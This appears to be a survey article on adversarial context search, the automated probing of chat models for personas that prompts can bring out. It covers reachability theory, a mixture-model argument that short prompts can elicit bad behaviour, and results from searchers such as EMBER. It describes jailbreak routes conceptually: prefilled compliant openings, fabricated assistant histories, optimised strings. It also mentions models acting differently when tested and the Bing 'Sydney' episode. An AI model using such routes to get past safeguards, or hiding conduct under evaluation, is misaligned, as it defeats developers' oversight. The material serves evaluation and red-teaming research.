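# Adversarial context search as a way to verify which personas prompts can bring out of a chat model

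## What a search over contexts is meant to establish

Adversarial context search tests chat models, the language models behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. A program writes inputs for a model, collects the replies, and keeps changing the inputs to look for behavior the model does not ordinarily show. The conclusions a tester can draw, especially from a search that finds nothing, depend on what the tester set out to establish and on how these models work.

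A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this computation, and they don't change in ordinary use. Replies from the same model therefore differ only because of random sampling or differences in the context, which can include the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from whoever runs the service), the earlier turns of the conversation, worked examples, documents and the output of tools.

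In pre-training, a chat model learns to continue all kinds of documents. To continue a story or a forum thread well, it has to represent the people in it. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's turns helpful, accurate and harmless. The resulting character is the default assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training mostly selects and refines this character from a large repertoire learned in pre-training. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) had earlier proposed, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, that what dialogue agents do is best described as role-play.

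A harmless example from Marks and colleagues shows how much a model's output depends on context. In a chat window, "Please write me a poem about cats" gets a poem. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same words, with the same weights but without the formatting that separates a user's turn from an assistant's, the model continued as though the sentence were a field in a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and a Python version number.

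In this context the assistant persona only disappeared, but in others a different persona replaces it. A persona is a stable pattern of self-description, values and conduct that the model shows across questions, so one rude reply does not count as one. A persona's behaviour can still vary between contexts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends, but remains one persona because the same values are behind both.

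### The search loop and its faults

Every context search runs the same loop. A searcher, which may be a program or another language model, proposes a context, and the target model replies. A judge decides whether the reply shows the behaviour in question, and the searcher uses the verdict to choose the next context.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, state this formally. A test case has an objective o, a conversation with inputs x₁ … xₙ and replies y₁ … yₙ, and a rubric r that maps the whole conversation to 1 or 0. The searcher looks for inputs that make r equal 1 or, more generally, for a distribution D(x) whose samples do so with high probability. One of their objectives is to get the target model to retract a correct answer. They report the success rate (the share of generated test cases that satisfy the rubric) and the query budget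 (the number of distinct queries to the target model). The two figures need to be read together, because a failure after ten queries is a different result from a failure after ten thousand.

Without the revising step, a search is only a fixed list of questions, which finds fewer failures over time. Huang and colleagues examined a February 2024 benchmark that tests for this same kind of retraction. Models released within a year passed nearly all of it, but searches that adapted to the target model's replies still found the failure in newer models.

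Each part of the loop can go wrong, and several of the faults produce results that look like good news. For example, an early version of the multi-turn searcher in Huang and colleagues got stuck sending the same message every turn, and the target model repeated itself in return. They added a penalty for overlap between consecutive turns. They also had the searcher choose a general strategy before writing each message, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of turns. A stuck searcher's long run of failures would look like a thorough search to anyone who hadn't read the transcripts.

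Each reply from the target model is a random sample. If the right context brings out a behaviour once in a thousand replies, a searcher that finds that context and draws ten replies will still miss the behaviour 99 times in 100. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness.

Judges sometimes flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's judgments of harmfulness with a human's on 200 samples and found 91.6% agreement, so the two differed on roughly one reply in twelve. An agreement rate doesn't separate false alarms from misses, but misses are a bigger problem for a search. A person who reads the hits can weed out false alarms, while a missed reply stays among the transcripts judged harmless, which nobody has much reason to reread.

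The judge can also mistake incoherent text for evidence that a persona is gone. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove an impolite persona from a model by editing its weights, and scored how completely it had been removed from 0 to 100. Two existing methods reached 73.7 and 75.0, but the quality of the replies fell to 1.1 and 1.0, also on a 100-point scale, because the edited models could no longer write coherent answers, polite or otherwise.

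When the searcher revises contexts to score higher with the judge, it compounds the judge's errors, because it learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. For example, if the rubric for retraction only checks for the phrase "I made a mistake", the searcher could satisfy it by asking the target model to repeat the phrase, even though the model wouldn't have retracted anything.

### Reachable, rare or absent

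Testers use this loop to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a persona can be reached, meaning that some permitted context brings it out. A single transcript proves this if the judge was right. One long conversation in February 2023 was enough to show this for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney. Under probing questions from the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot moved from ordinary help to declarations of love and fantasies about hacking.

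Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) analyse that conversation in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* and also make the claim a matter of degree. They define the minimum conversational length of an output as the length of the shortest series of user messages that produces it. In their toy example, the user asks for the capital of France and then for its population. The two messages total 53 characters, or 424 bits, so the minimum length for the sentence about the population of Paris is at most 424 bits. Any conversation that produces the output sets an upper bound like this, but failed attempts set a lower bound only if they cover every conversation shorter than that bound.

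A tester may instead want to show that the persona is rare in ordinary use, which is a claim about frequency that means nothing until someone states which users and conversations count as ordinary. Burden and colleagues express the risk from a model as a sum over users, conversations and outputs. Each term multiplies the harm the output does by the probability of the user, of the conversation given the user, and of the output given both. They consider the full sum practically infeasible to estimate, because the space of users and conversations is vast and ill-defined, the available data may be biased, and the dependencies shift over time. Narrower questions are more tractable. A sample of real conversations from one service is evidence of how often a persona appears there, and statistical bounds can express how strong that evidence is. A searcher's success rate can't replace such a sample,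 because a searcher may succeed half the time with wording that no customer will ever type, or never succeed because it overlooked wording that thousands type every day.

The strongest claim is absence, that no permitted context reaches the persona. Li and colleagues have a definition of this kind. They call a persona p "ε-inaccessible" in a model with weights θ if its expected expression satisfies

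E_p(θ; c, x) ≤ ε for every system prompt c in C(p) and every question x in X(p),

where C(p) contains the system prompts that describe the persona and request it, and X(p) the questions that give it an opening. The definition quantifies over all of them. The test uses five system prompts, worded separately from the ones used in training, and fifty questions, hence 250 contexts per persona, and reports an average. Suppose that 249 of these contexts drew no trace of the persona and one drew it at full strength every time. The score for forgetting would be 99.6 out of 100, and the persona would fail the definition at any tolerance below the maximum. Even C(p) is a restricted family, since a long conversation that leads to the persona without ever asking for it lies outside.

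No finite test can close this gap, so it is not a flaw particular to the benchmark. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, contexts of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10⁴⁷³.

Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible ones. Gibberish can also affect how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers with access to a model's weights have used optimisation to find strange strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. They suspect that such strings corrupt the model's rendition of the assistant rather than select another character. If so, the strings fall outside a claim about personas but would still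 bear on a claim about safety.

It may be possible in principle to show that no prompt can bring out a given persona. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many cases by arguing from structure, and formal work on reachable sets tries to do something similar for models. Without such an argument, a search that fails to find the persona is evidence of its absence only to the extent that there is reason to think the unexamined contexts resemble the examined ones.

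### Which contexts are permitted

All three claims use the word "permitted" or depend on it, and what is permitted varies with how a person accesses the model. Burden and colleagues note that many consumer chat windows let people write only the user's turns. Programming interfaces allow more. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers, describes a field for the system prompt, which can assign the model a role, and a limit of 100,000 messages per request.

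Developers can also make up the earlier part of a conversation. The caller normally sends the entire conversation through this interface with each request, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model. A searcher can therefore give the target model a history in which the assistant has already been speaking as somebody else for fifty turns, whereas someone at a chat window would have to coax the model into producing every one of those turns. On some recent Claude models, the caller can also insert a new system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt.

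The set of permitted contexts also changes over time. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for earlier models, recommended writing the first words of the model's reply, partly to keep a role-play character consistent. Models that don't support this now return an error when a request ends in a partial reply. This restriction matters because a reply tends to continue as it began. Marks and colleagues describe supplying a compliant opening as a common way to get answers to harmful requests. An interface rule like this removes contexts from the permitted set even if the weights stay the same. It can't be relied on when the weights are openly released, because whoever runs the model decides what text goes in.

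The most generous of these levels often leaves out some contexts that the others include, so absence there does not guarantee absence at the others. The company behind a chat window usually adds its own system prompt, and a tester who searches through the programming interface without that prompt is examining contexts that no customer of the chat window will meet. A claim of absence therefore has to name the interface and the text that the interface adds.

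### Performed and governing personas

If a searcher writes a system prompt that asks for an impolite character and the target model is impolite, the model has followed an instruction, and the searcher may not have learned anything else. In a discussion of training, Marks and colleagues distinguish praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, from praising the same child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act. Likewise, insecure code suggests malice if nobody asked for it, but is consistent with a helpful assistant if a user did.

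A performed persona is one that the model displays because the context requests it, and only within the limits of that request. A governing persona determines what the model does where the context does not specify. A judge needs both the context and the reply to tell them apart. Li and colleagues give their judge the question, the reply and a definition of the persona. This is enough to measure how strongly a reply expresses the persona, which was their purpose, but not to determine whether the model was only following a request.

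The distinction matters a good deal when the tester wants to predict what a model with access to tools will do on a task that no script covered. It matters less when the tester is checking for dangerous instructions, because those are just as usable when a fictional chemist recites them.

What a model calls itself is weak evidence of whether it has adopted a persona. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that it was a debugger and then asked its name. It gave its name as Qwen and described itself as a large language model, so it had taken on the job but not the identity. Their judge accordingly had separate labels for full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still identifies as an AI, and no role-play. But even full role-play does not determine the model's values. By their measure of internal activations, an angel and a demon are about equally far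 from the default assistant, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. They found this by assigning the role in one turn, alongside an unrelated question, and making the harmful request in the next. Some separation of this kind between requesting a persona and testing its conduct seems essential. Li and colleagues take a related precaution by writing questions that invite a persona without naming it, and by telling the judge not to count mere discussion of bad conduct.

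Whether "performing" is the right word is in dispute. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as holding that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, one of the three people behind the persona selection model, asks in reply what the model is doing when it continues a transcript whose speaker is named John F. Kennedy and says he was born in 1917. A tester can ask whether conduct carries over to unscripted tasks without settling this dispute.

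The possibility that the conduct belongs to no persona is harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who has knowledge up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would then be dishonest, so a search for a dishonest persona would find nothing, even though the assistant as a whole withholds information the model can provide.

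## Theory of how far a context can move a fixed model

To show that no context brings out a given persona, a tester would need a mathematical account of how text can affect a model with fixed weights. Researchers have worked out parts of this account. Some express the effect of a context as a temporary change to the weights. Others study which outputs a prompt can produce, or treat the model as a mixture of characters and calculate how much text it takes to shift the mixture.

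### Context as a temporary weight change

Developers can give a model a new persona by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights by training it further on new examples. A prompt can have a similar effect on the replies without changing the weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive an exact relation between prompting and changing the weights for a single block of a transformer, the architecture behind most chat models.

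A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward network. The attention layer starts from the token at the current position, mixes in information from other tokens in the context and outputs a list of numbers, the activation vector. The feedforward network first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix, W. In this simplified picture, the context can affect the feedforward network only through the activation vector.

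Let a be the activation vector without the context and a_C the vector with it. The block gives the same output without the context if W changes by a matrix M such that

(W + M)a = Wa_C.

With d for the difference a_C − a, this becomes Ma = Wd, and one solution is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying M by a turns aᵀa into ‖a‖², which cancels and leaves Wd. The matrix has rank one, because all its columns are multiples of the single vector Wd. It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Any other solution consists of M plus a matrix whose rows are perpendicular to a. Since the rows of M are multiples of a, the squares of the extra matrix come on top of those of M.

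For example, let W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], and suppose that the context changes the activation from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Then d = (0, 1), Wd = (2, 4) and ‖a‖² = 1, so M = [[2, 0], [4, 0]] and W + M = [[3, 2], [7, 4]]. The patched matrix takes (1, 0) to (3, 7), which is also where the original matrix takes (1, 1), so the next layer receives the same numbers either way.

This result is weaker than "prompting equals fine-tuning", because M depends on the activation at one position, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every token of every conversation. Suppose that attention outputs (2, 0) at another position, and that the same context changes this to (2, 1). The block should then compute W(2, 1) = (4, 10), but the patched matrix gives (6, 14). Any matrix that takes (1, 0) to (3, 7) must also take (2, 0) to (6, 14), so no single matrix works for both positions. *A Simple Generalisation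 of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to every position and every block, including the normalisation steps that real transformers use, with a separate update for each position.

The update is also temporary. It describes what the block computes while the context is present, but the model never calculates the update itself. Once the context is removed, the block's effective weights are W again, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its new weights in every later conversation.

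The relation holds in real language models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and several other model families. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and put its effect into the weights, recalculating the updates before each token to include the text generated so far. With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the prompted one at every step. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but common in practice, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens. A more numerically stable version of the update restored full agreement.

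The transfer preserved the annoyed robot persona only because the updates changed with every token. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that reusing one token's update while the model generates text freely breaks the equivalence. A fixed update can at best approximate a context's effect. Dherin and colleagues computed such an approximation for a one-layer transformer trained to predict the values of linear functions. They fitted a single matrix to the exact updates for up to 100 sample queries, and the matrix reproduced the context's effect on new queries more closely as they added samples. This task is much simpler than reproducing a persona in conversation with a single matrix.

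Dherin and colleagues also argue that the model in some sense learns from its context. When they add context tokens one at a time, the successive weight updates take the form of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. They concede that this is partly algebra, since any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their better evidence comes from a transformer trained on linear functions. Fine-tuning it on a set of examples and putting the same examples in its context reduced the error in similar ways, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions. Even so, Goldwaser and colleagues note that being able to rewrite a context as a weight change does not prove that the model runs such a learning algorithm.

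The bigger limitation for a tester is that, although the theorem gives every context an equivalent set of updates, a set of updates that produces a dangerous persona may not correspond to any context. The formula also holds for any pair of vectors a and a_C, even in a network with random weights, so it puts no limit on how far a context can move the model. Any limit would have to come from the activations that permitted text can produce.

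### Reachable outputs

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, the reachable set is the set of outcomes that inputs can achieve. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. A searcher adds a prompt u to a starting text x₀ that the model has to continue. The reachable set R(x₀) contains every output y that some u makes the model produce, and Rᵏ(x₀) contains those that a prompt of at most k tokens can produce. The definition excludes the trivial case in which the prompt itself writes y. The model always picks its most probable token, so its output is deterministic. Under this definition, a claim that a persona is absent means that no output expressing it is in the reachable set of any permitted starting text.

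Bhargava and colleagues estimated reachable sets for three open-weight models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, using Wikipedia snippets of 8 to 32 tokens. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a snippet, made the model produce a chosen next token. The search built the shortest prompts token by token and used the model's gradients to choose substitutions in longer ones, which requires access to the weights. It succeeded for over 97% of 5,000 snippets when the target was the token that came next in the article. For targets drawn from the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities, the success rate was at least 85%.

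The success rate was much lower when the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole list of tokens ranked by likelihood. On Falcon-7b, the searcher reached only 46.43% of these targets. But among those it did reach, a low rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A tester therefore can't rule out an output just because the model initially gives it a tiny probability.

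All the success rates are lower bounds on reachability, since a better algorithm or an eleventh token might have succeeded where the search failed. The 53.57% failure rate therefore doesn't show that more than half of the vocabulary was unreachable.

Bhargava and colleagues can prove, for a single attention layer, that no prompt of a given length will produce a particular output. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from the tokens, so it is the sum of a part from the fixed text and a part from the prompt. If the fixed text pulls the output away from a target vector, the prompt has to cancel that pull exactly. The researchers calculate an upper limit b on each prompt token's contribution, using the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the token vectors. When the pull exceeds k × b, no prompt of k tokens can produce the target.

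A claim of absence requires this kind of argument, but the theorem is far from a result about chat models. Chat models have many attention layers with feedforward networks in between. They also output the same token for a whole region of final vectors, while the theorem is about producing one exact vector. The threshold rises with k, so the theorem rules out less as prompts get longer.

### Control in conversation

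*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to dialogue. It treats each user message as an input and each reply as the new state, and adds a measurement that turns the reply into a value, such as its length or a formality score. The reachable set then contains the values that some sequence of messages can produce by a given turn from a given opening. A set of values is controllable if the user can reach all of them from every opening, and partly controllable if the user can do so from most openings. The paper also derives how many samples it takes to estimate these sets.

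In the main experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1 and, after each attempt, told the model whether the result was too formal or too informal. The experiment used three small, openly available models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Without worked examples, none covered the whole range within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range from an estimated 90% or more of openings, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot the requested value.

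Control also varied with the task and the model's size. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when the user asked for an even or odd number or for a string of a certain length, but it was poor at matching a requested level of formality. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the formality range. Even the largest still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, and that their guarantees don't apply to other inputs, measurements or openings.

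These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the inputs differ. Bhargava and colleagues optimised each prompt for its target, and ten unusual tokens could force an unlikely word out of Falcon-7b. Cheng and colleagues drew requests from a fixed template, and polite and explicit feedback couldn't get the right formality out of a newer model. They had checked that some input could produce the requested formality values, but their models didn't respond dependably to ordinary requests. A search limited to such requests would have missed values that the models could produce. For safety, this means that a model's failure to adopt a persona on request is poor evidence that no other wording would succeed.

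Neither experiment measured personas. In the Magic Word experiments, the searcher could use a different prompt for every pair of snippet and target token, but to bring out a persona, one context has to work across many questions, including ones the searcher hasn't seen. A prompt that makes the model answer "Yes" when asked whether it wants power may have no effect on how it handles someone's bank account, and the rest of the same reply may even contradict the "Yes".

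In another respect, a persona is easier to reach than a token. Any of many different sentences would express contempt for the user, whereas the experiment required one particular token. So the share of personas that prompts can reach may be higher than the 46.43% figure, just as it may be lower than the 97% figure. The formality experiment is closer to a persona test because it scores a whole reply. A tester could replace the formality score with a persona score, but would also have to keep the context fixed while varying the questions.

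### The mixture argument

The most direct theoretical case that prompts can bring out unwanted personas comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They model a language model's distribution over texts as a mixture

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. This resembles the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects the assistant from a repertoire of characters, but makes it precise enough to calculate with.

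A prompt changes the weights of the two sources in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. After a text s, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Text that P₋ is more likely to produce than P₊ raises these odds. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities measures the evidence in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If each token adds β nats on average, the odds become even after about ln(1/α)/β tokens. With α = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, that is about 138 tokens, roughly a paragraph. Another 46 tokens would bring the bad source's weight to 99%.

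The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad source rarer helps little. If α were 10⁻¹², a million times smaller, the odds would be even after 276 tokens instead of 138.

Wolf and colleagues count in sentences rather than tokens. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative value γ whatever text comes before. They then prove that for any margin ε, a prompt of

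(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the expected score of the whole model's next sentence below γ + ε. Further theorems cover common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more to overcome them. A caller who can write the assistant's earlier turns could avoid that cost. Drawing n replies and keeping the best adds only (ln n)/β sentences.

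A model doesn't come with separable components, so to get a P₋ for testing the argument, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to be disagreeable. They then fed the copy's output to the original. The original's predictions moved towards the copy's, and the original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the first measurements. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence.

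They also found that β was about five times smaller in the version of the model without post-training, and conjectured that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If so, the second effect could cancel or outweigh the first. Suppose post-training reduced α from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ and multiplied β by five. The logarithm would triple, but the required prompt would be 40% shorter.

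### Whether the premises hold

The theorem depends on its assumption about the mixture. Wolf and colleagues argue that training text comes from different sources, so a model of that text is a sum over them. They add that text on the good and bad sides of a behaviour forms separate clusters in the internal representations of Llama models. But a model may represent this distinction without its output being a mixture of two distributions, and post-training may not preserve the original sum.

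A mixture of the required kind gives the bad source a positive weight α, meaning a fixed chance that the entire text, however long, comes from that source. Occasional bad behaviour isn't enough to establish this. For example, a program might ignore its prompt and return an insult at random once in a thousand replies, so no prompt could make the insults more frequent. If the program contained a source that always insults, with weight α, it would produce n insults in a row with probability at least α. Its actual probability is 0.001ⁿ, which falls below any positive α once n is large enough. The Llama experiment is evidence that chat models behave more like such a mixture than like this program, but only for a few sentences and for simple attitudes such as disagreeableness.

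Whether training can reduce α to zero also depends on persistence. Language models ordinarily give every token some positive probability, so training can't make a bad sentence impossible. It could, however, teach the model to return to the default assistant with some minimum probability after every sentence, whatever came before. A source that never breaks character would then have a weight of exactly zero. The theorem would no longer apply, but a prompt might still bring out bad behaviour often, if not indefinitely. Making α small but not zero offers little protection. At 0.1 nats per token, a context of 100,000 tokens supplies 10,000 nats, enough to overcome any α above about 10⁻⁴³⁴³.

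That calculation assumes evidence accumulates at a steady rate, and it may not. A helpful assistant that writes novels on request will sometimes produce pages of a villain's speech. Once the text is clearly a villain's monologue, an assistant playing a role may be nearly as likely to continue it as a truly malicious source. Suppose β starts at 0.1 and halves every 50 tokens. The total evidence then never exceeds about 7 nats, and a source with α = 10⁻⁶ levels off at a weight a little above one in a thousand, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues show that their result can still hold if β declines as a power law, but no theorem of this type can hold if the total evidence stays too small.

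The reachability experiments fit the formula only loosely. If rarity determined prompt length, unlikely tokens should have needed longer prompts than likely ones, but Bhargava and colleagues found almost no such pattern among the tokens they reached. This doesn't refute the formula, because a token is not a source of text and β may differ greatly between targets. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the mixture paper for the finding that models take longer to steer when the existing text conflicts with the goal. They chose openings unrelated to formality to avoid this effect and still found control incomplete, so contrary evidence in the context is not the only thing that makes a model hard to steer.

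A searcher also has to find the right tokens. The proof constructs them by sampling from P₋, and Wolf and colleagues show that most samples work if they are long enough. They acknowledge that nobody has access to the true P₋ in practice, so they used a fine-tuned copy. That worked because they knew which behaviour they wanted and had a dataset of statements expressing it. A tester worried about a known persona can do the same, at least with open weights, or can ask another model to write in character. For a persona that nobody has thought of, there is no such text to sample from, so even if a short prompt would bring it out, every search could miss it.

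## Experiments with automated search for prompts and conversations

Automated prompt search methods differ mainly in how much they learn from the target model and in what they reward. These differences affect how often the methods succeed and how many different failures they find.

### Three families of searchers

Huang and colleagues sort existing methods into three families by how they use the target model. Methods that rely on prior knowledge create tests without using the target model. A researcher writes the tests, or asks a language model for messages likely to bring out the behaviour, and every target model gets the same tests.

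Offline methods learn from replies that the target model gave to other queries. A common approach is to collect conversations with the target model and train a searcher to predict the user's message from the reply. Given a reply the tester wants, the searcher can then suggest a message that might produce it. Huang and colleagues also classify a method as offline if it uses an off-the-shelf model to read the conversation so far and write the next turn. This model takes the target model's earlier replies into account, but it cannot try out its next message and improve it. Auditing tools such as Petri work roughly this way.

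Online methods send the searcher's own messages to the target model and train the searcher on the results. Huang and colleagues built one called EMBER. Its searcher is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model instructed to play a user and bring out a stated behaviour. From a given opening, the searcher writes 32 alternative messages, each preceded by a few words on its strategy, such as "Challenge the answer". The target model replies to each. In the two-turn version, each of the 32 conversations continues with one more message and reply. Trying 32 alternatives again at the second turn would produce 1,024 conversations, and at a third turn 32,768.

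A reward function scores each conversation. EMBER compares a score r with the others from the same opening using (r − μ)/σ, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 32 conversations succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each success counts for +2.6 and each failure for −0.4. Training makes the successful messages more probable and the others less so, and limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Training applies only to tokens the searcher wrote. The searcher also reads the target model's replies before writing its second message, but training on those replies would teach it to write like the target model.

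If all 32 conversations score the same, the searcher learns nothing from comparing them. A reward given only for complete success therefore provides no guidance until the first success. When the goal is to make the target model retract a correct answer, EMBER avoids this problem by basing the reward on the probability that the target model assigns to "I made a mistake" and similar phrases. A message that makes such a phrase slightly more likely earns a higher reward even if the phrase never appears. This requires access to the target model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide.

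### Results for the three families

Huang and colleagues compared the families on three tasks. The retraction task has 73 cases from MT-Bench-101, the February 2024 benchmark that newer models had nearly all passed. The memory task has 20 cases in which the user has mentioned a preference, such as a dietary restriction, and the searcher looks for a reply that violates it. In the jailbreaking task, the searcher tries to make the target model produce each of 574 harmful statements. The targets were five open-weight Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of test cases that brought out the behaviour, averaged over the five models.

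| Searcher | Retraction | Memory | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark (prior knowledge) | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Prompted model (prior knowledge) | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Model trained on past conversations (offline) | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn (online) | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two turns (online) | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the online results as 45%, 19% and 77%. These averages correspond to the better version of EMBER for each target model, and a tester can only identify that version after running both.

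On the retraction task, feedback from the target model made the search much more successful. The old benchmark found no failures in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B or Qwen3 14B, and only one (1.4%) in the largest Qwen3 model. EMBER's better version succeeded in 21% to 52% of cases on the same models.

On the memory task, however, the existing benchmark did better on average than either version of EMBER. On the three smallest target models, the benchmark succeeded in 35% to 40% of cases, compared with 20% to 25% for the two-turn searcher. On the two larger models it found only one failure in 20 cases, and EMBER did better. With so few cases the percentages are rough, but they show that an adaptive searcher can miss failures that hand-written tests find.

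The online searchers needed a few thousand queries per task. On the retraction task, the one-turn version used at most 7,008 queries, from three passes over 73 cases with 32 messages per case in each pass. The offline searcher learned from 140,000 conversations for each target model, but the same searcher was then used for all three tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that offline methods could become more efficient when a tester is looking for more than a hundred behaviours.

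With the number of training passes held fixed, the success rate and the return per query both fell as the number of generated turns rose from one to three. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer conversations make it harder to attribute the reward to a particular message, and that the searcher initially produces more direct attempts than ones that first lead the conversation elsewhere. The searcher also tended to slip back into the assistant's role after two turns. Because these are weaknesses of the searcher, the results are not evidence that long conversations are safer. They also leave open whether a persona might emerge gradually over dozens of turns.

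The searcher's instructions had a large effect too. On the retraction task against the Mistral model, a searcher that had to infer its goal from the rewards succeeded less than 10% of the time. Stating the goal raised this to about 40%, and having the searcher write a strategy before each message raised it to almost 80%. The target model was the same throughout, so testing it with only the first version of the searcher would have made it look more resistant than it was.

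On the memory task, Huang and colleagues trained the searchers with one judge and scored the final results with a larger one, to make it harder for the searchers to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also checked samples of the automated verdicts by hand. The automated check found 83% of the real violations on the memory task and 96% on the jailbreaking task.

### Investigator agents

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) comes partly from Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. The researchers train a searcher, which they call an investigator, to write a prompt to elicit any desired reply. Once trained, it can be applied to new replies without starting the search over.

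They first trained a reverse model, which predicts a prompt from the reply it produced. To collect training data, they sent a million excerpts of web text to the target model and recorded its replies. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict each excerpt from its reply. The prompts it generates are usually on the right topic but don't reliably make the target model produce the desired text.

Preference training improves investigator models. The investigator writes several candidate prompts for each desired reply, and these are ranked by how likely the target model is to give that reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then trains the investigator to favour the higher-ranked prompts. In some runs, the investigator learned mainly to ask the target model to repeat the desired text. This satisfies the objective but shows the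 tester only that the model can repeat text.

To find other strategies, the researchers repeat the preference training several times and change the reward each time. For a prompt x and a desired reply y, it becomes

ln p(y | x) − λ ln p_old(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the target model's probability of giving the reply and p_old(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators, averaged together, would have written the prompt. The second term is a bonus for novelty. In one of their experiments λ is 0.5. Suppose that a familiar prompt has ln p = −1 and ln p_old = −4, while a new one has ln p = −3 and ln p_old = −20. The familiar prompt scores 1 and the new one scores 7, although the new one is less effective. After each round the new investigator joins the average, so its own favourite strategy earns a smaller bonus in the next. A separate term keeps the prompts close to ordinary text,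 since gibberish would otherwise collect the largest bonus of all. The procedure follows the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimisation method that solves a simplified problem at each step and mixes the solution into a running average.

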